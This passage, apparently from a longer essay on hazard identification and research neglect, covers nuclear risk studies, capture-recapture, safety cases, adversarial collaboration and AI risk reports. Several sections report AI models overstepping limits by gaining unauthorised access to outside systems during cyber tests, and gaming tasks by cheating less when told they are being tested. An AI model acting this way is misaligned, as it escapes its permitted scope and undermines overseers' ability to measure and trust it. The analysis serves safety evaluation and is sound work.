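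The list of dangers depends on who does the analysis as well as on the method. In 2009, Nada Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams carry out separate FMEAs of how their hospitals used the same two antibiotics. Only 17% of the failures they listed were common to both teams. Different methods can also give similar results, as FMEA and STPA did when Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared them on a car's collision avoidance system.

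These studies count items, so a trivial omission counts as much as a deadly one. Leveson describes a test that avoids this problem. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded largely by power companies, had experts apply several methods to part of a nuclear plant without telling them about an accident that had occurred in a plant of that design. By Leveson's account, only the STPA team found the accident scenario. Leveson has an interest in that result, and the test covered only one system. Still, this kind of test is much more informative than comparing lists, because the analysts had no part in deciding what counted as the right answer.

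### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk of accidents that had never happened. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. To estimate how often a safety system would fail, they drew fault trees, which work backwards from the failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence happens once in 100,000 years. The team added up the frequencies of the sequences that ended in a melted core and got a risk of about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

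A sequence that nobody has drawn adds nothing to this total, so leaving out a dangerous one always makes the reactor look safer. The NRC later asked seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered the method sound but were certain the study had understated its margin of error. Harold Lewis, the physicist who chaired the group, said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that they had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk itself.

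In a chapter on completeness, the group concluded that event trees and fault trees can never be complete "in a mathematical sense". The practical question was whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. The group considered an omission important if the missing contribution would at least double the overall risk.

The experts couldn't agree on whether the study met this standard. In the three years since its publication, nobody had found a missing sequence that would double the estimate. Reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough that some precursors (smaller events that might have led to a major accident) could have exposed gaps in the list. The only event that might have done so was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which began when a worker used a candle to look for air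 leaks. Some members therefore thought that unlisted sequences would increase the risk by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the true risk of such a complex system was well below the limit set by experience.

That limit was weak. Suppose reactors had run for 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. If the true risk were one in 100 per year, the chance of seeing no meltdowns would be only 5%, so a risk that high would be unlikely. But if the true risk were one in 2,000 per year, ten times the study's estimate, the chance would be 86%. The lack of unexpected precursors was better evidence, because precursors should be much more common than meltdowns.

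The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. EPRI's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study's numbers, arguing that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of less than four and had most likely overstated it.

Then, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. According to a later NRC history, the accident restored the study's reputation. The study had ranked small leaks and human errors among the important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained a few months earlier that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. The list had included roughly the right danger, but the regulator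 had not done enough about it. This was a success for systematic hazard identification, though a single accident can't show how many other dangers were missing from the list.

### Complete relative to a model

People can prove that some lists are complete. If a HAZOP team studies three flows with seven guide words, its table has 21 boxes, and a computer can confirm that the team has considered each one. STPA analysts can similarly check that they have asked all four questions about every command in their diagram. Software engineers go further with model checkers, programs that explore every state a finite model can reach and can therefore prove that none is dangerous, if that is the case.

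These proofs are useful because tired people skip boxes. But they show only that a list is complete relative to a model, and no check inside the model can show that the model matches the world. If all three flows are inside the pump, none of the 21 boxes covers the relative who presses the button. Someone could add visitors to the model and check it again, but the new proof wouldn't cover anything the larger model still leaves out.

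A system can meet every listed requirement and still be dangerous if the list omits a hazard. On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 descended far too fast towards Strasbourg and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators couldn't establish the cause with certainty, but thought crew error was more likely than an equipment fault. The pilots could set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and small window. In one mode, "-3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, at which the aircraft would lose about 800 feet a minute. In the other, "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. If the crew believed they had selected an angle, the autopilot did what its specification required, and verifying every requirement would have revealed no fault. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speeds with all four digits.

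The computer scientist John Rushby showed in 2002 that a model checker can find some problems of this kind. In an MD-88 airliner, a pilot who adjusted the rate of climb just as the autopilot began to level off could unintentionally cancel the levelling off, and the aircraft would climb past its assigned altitude. Rushby modelled the autopilot together with a simple version of what a pilot would expect it to do, and the checker found the sequence in which the autopilot's behaviour differed from that expectation. But Rushby already knew from a simulator study that this had happened to pilots. The checker could find the mismatch only after someone had decided to include the pilot's expectations in the model.

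### Can we estimate what is missing?

We often estimate the size of a group without seeing all its members, so perhaps we can estimate how many dangers a list leaves out. This is the best reply to the worry about completeness, because a decision-maker who knows that little is missing may not need a complete list.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then seeing how many of a second catch have marks. This is called capture-recapture, and it works for hazards too. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards in a system and another team, working separately, finds 25, of which 15 are also on the first list. The second team found half of the hazards that the first team had found. If it also found half of all the hazards, its 25 imply a total of 50:

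total ≈ 30 × 25 / 15 = 50

Suppose one team lists 30 hazards, another lists 25, and 15 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 25 / 15 = 50. The teams found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different hazards, so about ten are missing. If the lists instead have 24 hazards in common, the estimated total is 30 × 25 / 24 ≈ 31, and the teams found 31, which suggests that nothing is missing.

The formula assumes that the second team is as likely to find a hazard that the first team missed as one that it found. Two copies of the same AI system would break this assumption. Suppose there are really 50 hazards, but the system's training has left it unable to think of 19 of them. Each copy searches the other 31 with some random variation. If one copy finds 30 of these and the other finds 25, we should expect about 30 × 25 / 31 ≈ 24 in common. The estimate is then 31, as before. It is accurate for the hazards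 that the system can think of, but the 19 shared blind spots have no effect on it. Running a hundred more copies would make the estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to 50. (A safety assessment that treats such copies as independent evidence has a similar problem.)

Two careful teams could produce the same list if there really were only 31 hazards. We can't tell from the lists alone whether that is why they match, so we need to know something about the teams.

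Even when the teams are independent, the estimate can be too low, because some hazards are easier to notice than others. Suppose that 20 of the 50 hazards are obvious and each team finds 90% of them, while the other 30 are obscure and each team finds 10%. On average, each team finds 21 hazards, and about 16.5 of them are on both lists. The estimated total is 21 × 21 / 16.5 ≈ 27, although there are 50. The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the work. If the second team avoids hazards the first has listed and they share only three, the estimate rises to 250.

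Software engineers have tried capture-recapture on faults in programs and documents, where researchers can sometimes count the real total afterwards. Lionel Briand and colleagues found in 2000 that the estimates tended to be too low, and that none of the versions they tested was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. So the method is more useful for showing that a search was inadequate than that it was thorough. If two good teams didn't divide the work and still found few of the same hazards, both probably missed many more.

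An investigator can also test a search on known cases. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

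This is encouraging, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. But a search that caught 70% would find all four 24% of the time. All four incidents also occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Finding them again is weaker evidence that the search would have caught a different kind of incident, especially one that left no obvious trace of internet access.

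If many incidents have been recorded, a formula developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good can estimate how often new kinds will appear. Suppose an airline has recorded 100 incidents, and eight of them were each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 8%. This estimate works only if future incidents resemble past ones, and it doesn't indicate how severe the new kinds will be. An AI developer has fewer years of experience than an airline, and each new model may fail in ways that its predecessors couldn't.

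### Writing down the doubts

In several industries, a company has to set out its hazards and precautions in a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but doesn't guarantee that anyone has found the main dangers. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had "missed the key dangers". People working on the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left many of the hazards they listed unresolved.

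Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), in which safety cases record defeaters, or specific reasons to doubt the argument. Suppose a developer claims that a monitor will stop an AI model from deleting customers' files, and cites 1,000 successful tests. One defeater is that the test files were much smaller than real ones. Another is that the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The developer has to rebut each defeater with evidence, change the system, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The defeaters stay in the record so that later reviewers can see which doubts the developer considered and why it dismissed any of them.

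This approach also makes the assumption of completeness explicit. If the developer argues that a model is safe because each of twenty hazards has been dealt with, the developer must also claim that there are no other important hazards and give evidence for that claim. A critic can attack that claim directly. Bloomfield and Rushby want the final argument to be strong enough that no credible new doubt would change the decision. But the developer can't show this just by answering the doubts already recorded, because the list of doubts may be incomplete too.

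### How AI developers deal with unlisted dangers

Anthropic organised its February 2026 risk report around pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Its August report lists eight pathways for misalignment and includes harm by any other route as a separate term in the calculation, which is better than leaving it out. The company rates that term as low, but its argument is mostly that people thought carefully about what could go wrong and came up with these eight, which a sincere HAZOP team could also say about its 21 boxes.

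The February report left out a source of risk, the platforms where contractors rated and tested models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how the filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons had not been running on these platforms. About 50,000 people had access over eleven months. Nobody could have found the omission by verifying the report's claims about the sources it did consider. Anthropic later had Claude scan the conversations, and staff read a sample of those flagged and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that it was now more likely to have other such problems that it did not know about.

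That is a sensible inference, and Anthropic made a similar one about misalignment. In August it raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web reports that the company thought its original arguments probably still supported "very low", so it was in effect adding a margin for what those arguments might have missed. But it chose the size of that margin by judgement, and no calculation showed that one step was enough.

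Outsiders can also point out omissions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that part of the February report missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Narrowing a claim makes it easier to defend. In a correction to its April risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that some passages concerned failures like those it had already identified in that model, "not all future alignment risks". The correction made the assessment more accurate, but readers had to look elsewhere for information about other failures.

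### When the model suspects a test

Even if a developer has listed the right danger, its tests may not cover the conditions in which the danger would appear. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

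Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the tests represent real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But suppose the model identifies 960 of the runs as likely tests and might behave differently when it doesn't. Only the other 40 runs then provide evidence about that case, and the upper limit on the rate rises to about 7%. More tests of the same kind would lower this limit slowly, because the model would identify 96% of those as likely tests too.

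The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. Its behaviour in tests may also carry over to real use if it is equally suspicious there. The developer needs to know whether suspicion changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that when Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity in its own audits, it linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

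In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a closely related model, a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and telling a model that it is being tested may not have the same effect as the model suspecting it without being told. But a developer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the sentence would have underestimated its rate of cheating by a factor of almost five.

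More realistic tests may reduce the problem. In an AISI test, four models from 2025 did little better than chance at telling simulated coding sessions from records of real ones. Later models may be harder to fool. A developer could also rely less on tests and more on monitoring the model in use, which might catch dangers that nobody listed. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

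## Do rival teams expose the questions that others miss?

Capture-recapture makes a search look more thorough than it was when both teams tend to miss the same questions, so a developer might want a second team that disagrees with the first. Scientists have a formal way of working with opponents, called adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides of a dispute design an experiment together and agree in advance what each possible result would mean. A neutral party often runs the experiment.

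The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" in the 1980s. He had come up with the approach while settling a theoretical feud with Anne Treisman, his colleague and wife, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). An *Erratum* (2001) to one of Kahneman's papers acknowledged that other psychologists had already done something similar.

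### How opponents agree on a test

That paper was about a famous puzzle. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make this mistake because they compare Linda with a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought it would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description and worded the question clearly. Some people might take "bank tellers and feminists" to include everyone who is either, so Hertwig suggested "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman predicted that people would still make the mistake with that wording.

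*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports experiments in which Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Each group of students estimated how many people fit a different description, and every student also estimated an unrelated "filler", the number of high school teachers. The average estimate was 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for Hertwig's phrase, so Kahneman seemed to be right. Hertwig then proposed dropping the filler. Without it, the averages were 21.4 and 21.8, and the mistake disappeared. Kahneman proposed a third experiment with five fillers, and the mistake returned.

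From this experience, Mellers and colleagues drew up a procedure for others to follow:

1. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and explains how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records this so that nobody can misremember it.
2. Both sides accept that the first experiment will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more.
3. The arbiter controls the data, and can publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
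4. Everyone signs the same paper. If the two sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion, within a length agreed in advance.
5. They work to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.

Hertwig and Kahneman never agreed on why the fillers mattered, but neither had expected them to matter so much. An adversarial collaboration can therefore raise a new question, especially if its rules allow a second experiment. Here the new question was very close to the original dispute.

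### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is probably at the back of the brain.

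Both theories already had published evidence in their favour. But Quanta Magazine reports that Itay Yaron, a doctoral student, surveyed more than 400 experiments on consciousness and found that an experiment's design was usually enough to predict which theory it would support. As with the deception detector, the results could all be real even though researchers had chosen settings that suited their theory.

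Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They used fMRI scanners for 120 people, magnetic sensors for 102, and electrodes inside the brain for 34 patients with epilepsy. Supporters of both theories helped set the predictions and the criteria for passing, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

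| Question | What GNWT predicted, and the result | What IIT predicted, and the result |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone is seeing? | The front. It revealed the kind of picture, but mostly not which way the picture faced. | The back. It revealed both. |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears. The second burst was missing. | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts. Some electrodes showed this. |
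| Which regions act in step? | The front and the areas that recognise pictures, briefly. The planned measure didn't show this, but another one did. | Areas within the back, for as long as the picture lasts. They did not. |

The worst result for global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) was the missing second burst of activity. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern, although the same method detected it elsewhere in the brain. The worst result for integrated information theory (IIT) was the lack of sustained synchrony. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

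Kahneman, who advised the project, had warned its leaders that opponents don't change their minds. When they see an inconvenient result, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points". Melanie Boly, who supports IIT, suggested that the synchrony was missing because of limited sampling. Her explanation has some merit, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for the prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Stanislas Dehaene, the chief architect of GNWT, suspected that people's minds had wandered before the picture disappeared.

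A later defence of GNWT, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, counts the burst at picture onset as a successful prediction. It also objects that the study used only clearly visible pictures and so could not compare conscious with unconscious perception, which is the theory's main subject. Dehaene had preferred a different experiment that did make the comparison, so the objection isn't just an excuse made up afterwards. But using clearly visible pictures also meant that nobody could blame a failed prediction on a weak signal.

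The advance agreement still helped, because readers can distinguish what each side predicted from what it said later. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times (2025) that the best we can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

### What two opponents leave out

Alex Lepauvre, who worked on the study, said in idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), "There are over twenty theories of consciousness out there. We've tested two." A 2021 survey counted 29 theories, which makes 406 possible pairs. The project took about seven years from planning to publication. At that pace, ten groups working in parallel would need more than 280 years to test every pair. One experiment can test more than two theories, but *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes the approach as unworkable for the whole field.

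The need for a clear disagreement also limits which theories and questions researchers can test. The organisers wanted to include higher-order theories, which also give the front of the brain an important role, but couldn't find predictions that distinguished them from GNWT. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from another of these collaborations, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can push researchers towards peripheral questions. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) similarly notes that the predictions in the GNWT and IIT study did not test the core claims of either theory, but regards this as unavoidable if the two are to be compared at all.

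If two teams disagree about whether a new training method stops an AI model from scheming or only teaches it to hide the scheming, an adversarial collaboration would be a good way to find out. But if both teams assume that the model will work in short sessions, they could settle their dispute without learning anything about a model that runs unattended for a month. Adversarial collaboration works on questions that the two sides answer differently, so it doesn't help with a question that neither has asked.

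### Spreading researchers over several approaches

Rival research programmes don't have to agree on a test, so together they might cover more questions. But it is hard to get researchers to join the less promising ones. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that ambition can help. Suppose 20 scientists are working on a problem and approach A looks better than approach B. If all 20 choose A, they have a 60% chance of solving it. If 15 choose A and five choose B, A has a 57% chance of working and B has a 19% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 65%, so the community does better by splitting up.

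Scientists who each pick the approach most likely to work will all choose A. With all 20 on A, each has a 60% / 20 = 3% chance of being the one who solves the problem. If a lone scientist on B would have a 4% chance, a scientist who wants credit will switch. Others will follow until the odds are equal, which happens here with 15 on A and five on B, since 57% / 15 and 19% / 5 are both 3.8%. (This ignores the possibility that both approaches work.) The numbers won't always come out so neatly, but scientists who seek credit can divide the work better than selfless ones.

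In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defends the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so the custom rewards scientists roughly according to the benefit they bring.

Credit can only draw researchers to problems whose solutions others would admire. It gives them little reason to work on a problem that nobody has noticed, and short contracts can keep them from working even on well-known problems.

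Even if scientists start out on different approaches, they may abandon one too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using the model of two treatments that Weatherall and colleagues later adapted to include a propagandist. If every scientist sees every result, a few unlucky trials can persuade them all to give up on the better treatment, and then nobody runs the tests that would reveal the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, the misleading results spread more slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep testing the better treatment. In Zollman's model, communities with fewer connections were slower but more often right.

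*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that the benefit of less communication depends on how much better the new treatment is and how many scientists there are. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten scientists who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the benefit fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger communities also gained little. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, a fully connected community found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and a sparse one 100% of the time, but the sparse one took 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

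The effect therefore appears in the model only on hard problems, where differences are small, samples are small or researchers are few. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that even then other remedies work better, such as stubborn scientists who keep testing both treatments, or a rule requiring more data before anyone drops one. The most famous historical example is also doubtful. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) argue in *Rethinking the History of peptic ulcer disease* that researchers had already abandoned the correct idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers before the influential 1950s study that philosophers often blamed for its rejection.

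A more general lesson has held up better. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many ways of improving a group's decisions work by preserving different solutions for a while. But everyone in Zollman's model knows about both treatments from the beginning. Diversity stops these simulated scientists from dropping one treatment too early, but it cannot lead them to think of a third.

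### Critics with different assumptions

Helen Longino's account of criticism comes closer to explaining how people find a missing question. Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that data support a theory only together with background assumptions, and that people who all share an assumption are unlikely to notice it. One of the book's examples is the chipped stones that early humans left. Anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting had driven human evolution saw the stones as hunting tools. Others, who thought women's gathering had been more important, saw them as tools for preparing plants. Checking the age and shape of every stone would not have settled which view was right, but the second group's objection showed that there was an assumption to examine.

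Longino later listed what a community needs for such criticism to work: places to publish it, a willingness to change in response, some shared standards, and enough equality that powerful people can't ignore it. The residents who sampled air beside the Louisiana refineries had different assumptions from the officials, but the officials could dismiss their results.

This remedy is limited because nobody can know in advance which differences between critics will matter. A developer could recruit a biologist and an economist to criticise its safety research, and both might share the assumption that turns out to be wrong. Their criticism would still be more useful than that of two people from the same laboratory.

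### Can AI agents be real rivals?

AI agents could make it much easier to challenge research findings. Researchers have long known that they should try to break their own findings, but doing so takes time that they could spend writing another paper. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that if an agent can analyse data with almost no human effort, it can also try to refute the analysis just as easily. They want researchers to treat a result as incomplete until it comes with their best attempt to refute it. Journals would ask for code that runs, and reviewers would use an agent to try to break the main claim.

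An opponent can mislead people too. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. The first reported that symptoms fell by 0.045 points on a standard questionnaire for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre (p = 0.0006). The second reported an effect close to zero (p = 0.855).

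These results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out. An agent told to refute a claim can therefore appear to succeed by choosing a weak test, unless both sides agree in advance what would count as a refutation.

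POPPER, a system that Fa and Culjak describe, is a better-designed opponent. It plans a series of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and controls the rate of false positives. It did about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. However, it works only with existing databases, so it can't test anything nobody has measured. This would be less of a problem in alignment research, where an agent can often run a new experiment on the model itself.

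People may also have to check the opponents' work. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a system for testing research claims in which AI reviewers, not human experts, approved the tests. The paper warns that passing the tests does not certify a claim, and that its results don't show that the tests would hold up under independent human review.

Finding a question that other agents missed is harder than attacking a claim they made, and it requires agents that think differently from one another. Early evidence was discouraging. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a language model generated 4,000 research ideas on a topic, but only about 200 were distinct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the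 time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may have more varied ideas. Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that coding agents rival human social scientists in the diversity of their methods. But agents can use a wide range of methods and still all omit the same ones, as they did in the studies by Gao and Xiao and by Miao and colleagues.

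Telling agents to disagree helps to some extent. Miao's agents explored different methods when they had opposing personas, so a developer could use personas to search more of the options that a model can already produce. The developer would be wise to add models from other companies and people with different training. If the developer suspects that an agent is working against them, a copy of that agent is a poor choice of critic, because it may have the same goal.

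Besides asking the rivals to break the fifty results, the developer could ask them which missing experiment would be most likely to change the decision to deploy. They might produce hundreds of suggestions, and the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad at separating the most damaging faults from minor ones. So the developer would need to find out whether the rivals' top suggestions were any good. It could take an old set of safety studies that missed a problem, hide what happened later, and see which rivals ask for the experiment that would have revealed the problem. EPRI tested hazard analysis methods on the nuclear plant this way. The problem would have to be one that the company had never made public, since otherwise the answer might be in the agents' training data.

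## Can neglect be measured?

A rival team will ask for a missing experiment only if one of its members notices it is missing. Researchers have also tried to measure neglect by comparing what a field has studied with a list of what it could or should have studied. The methods differ mainly in where that list comes from.

### Comparing research with need

In medicine, the list usually consists of diseases, weighted by the harm they do. Around 2000, people began to talk about a "10/90 gap", meaning that only about 10% of the world's medical research money went to the diseases behind about 90% of its health problems. Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, note that this estimate is disputed and may be out of date, but they found a large imbalance in newer data. They used what we can call an attention ratio:

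attention ratio = share of papers / share of burden

A disease that causes 20% of the burden and gets 2% of the papers has a ratio of 2 / 20 = 0.1. If research were proportional to burden, every disease would have a ratio of 1.

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues compared the burden of 134 diseases with the number of papers published on them from 2010 to 2014. They measured burden in disability-adjusted life years, which count years lost to early death or disability. Diseases that weigh most heavily on rich countries, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's, caused 13% of the burden and got 34% of the papers, a papers-to-burden ratio of 2.6. Diseases that occur almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria, caused 14% of the burden and got 4% of the papers, a ratio of about 0.3.

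The main reason is that rich countries produce nearly 80% of the papers but bear only 10% of the disease burden. The papers that 23 large drug companies wrote or funded had much the same focus as all the others, which suggests that public funders are not filling the gaps that companies leave. According to Yegros-Yegros and colleagues, an earlier study, *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, found that research efforts rose with the market for treatments but not with the global burden of disease.

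A low ratio doesn't prove that a disease needs more research. Doctors already know how to treat many complications of pregnancy, for example, but many women can't get the treatment, and another laboratory study wouldn't help them. Other diseases may cause enormous harm but give researchers no promising way to make progress. *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed* points out that need also depends on which knowledge and products are missing, and that people have assessed this only occasionally and for some diseases.

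### Grids with empty cells

An evidence gap map is a grid with interventions down the side and outcomes across the top. Each cell contains the studies of one intervention's effect on one outcome, so a reader can see at a glance which combinations nobody has studied. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which examines whether aid programmes work, pioneered these maps. A developer could make one for the research agent's fifty results:

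| Safeguard | Lying to users | Cheating on tasks | Leaking data | Sabotaging research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 14 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Monitors | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Limits on access | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Four of the twelve cells are empty, but they don't all matter equally. One is empty for a good reason, since limiting a model's access to files won't stop it from lying. The sabotage column is more worrying because it contains only one study.

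The gaps depend on how the developer draws the grid. If the developer merges the last two columns into "harmful actions", the merged column contains 3, 3 and 4 studies and the gap disappears. If the developer splits "lying to users" into short conversations and month-long projects, the 14 studies in the fullest cell might all concern short conversations. A full cell can also contain only weak studies.

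### Asking the people affected

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative set up in 2004, gets its list of research questions from patients, carers and clinicians. For each condition, it forms a partnership that surveys them with an open question, such as "What questions about X would you like to see answered by research?" The organisers merge similar replies and remove questions that up-to-date reviews have already answered. A public vote cuts the list to 30 or fewer, and a workshop then ranks the top ten.

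In *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (2015), Crowe, Fenton and colleagues compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with samples of trials recruiting patients in the UK. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the priorities, compared with 37% in non-commercial trials and 86% in commercial ones. Exercise, diet, education, psychological therapy and the like made up 59% of the treatments in patients’ and clinicians’ priorities, but less than 3% of those in commercial trials.

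Some of this mismatch has causes other than neglect. A drug trial is usually easier to design than a trial of physical therapy, and a registry of trials may miss questions that researchers would answer in other ways. But some questions that matter to patients may never occur to researchers. The asthma partnership revealed strong support for research on breathing exercises. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said that they would never have discovered this support without the partnership. A funder then paid for a trial.

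People can ask only about problems they have noticed or heard of. *Commentary on Patient Advocacy and Research Priorities in Olfactory and Gustatory Disorders* uses the term "known unknowns" for the questions that partnerships rank. If a hospital used an AI model to write up patients' notes, its nurses might complain that the model left out allergies, and a developer could learn a lot from those complaints. The nurses would be much less likely to ask about scheming, because they wouldn't notice it if it succeeded.

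### Counting within a known set

Biologists have an unusually good list of possible research subjects, because the Human Genome Project identified nearly all the genes that carry instructions for making proteins, whether or not anyone found them interesting. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that 27% of these genes had never been the focus of a full publication, while 5% accounted for half of the literature.

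Importance explains only part of this difference. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to show genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a disease, but they received about thirteen times as much attention as the least-studied genes. Stoeger and colleagues used just 15 features of a gene, including its length and how much of its product cells make, to predict much of the attention it received. Biologists had long suspected that such features made some genes easier to study with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, made the predictions much better.

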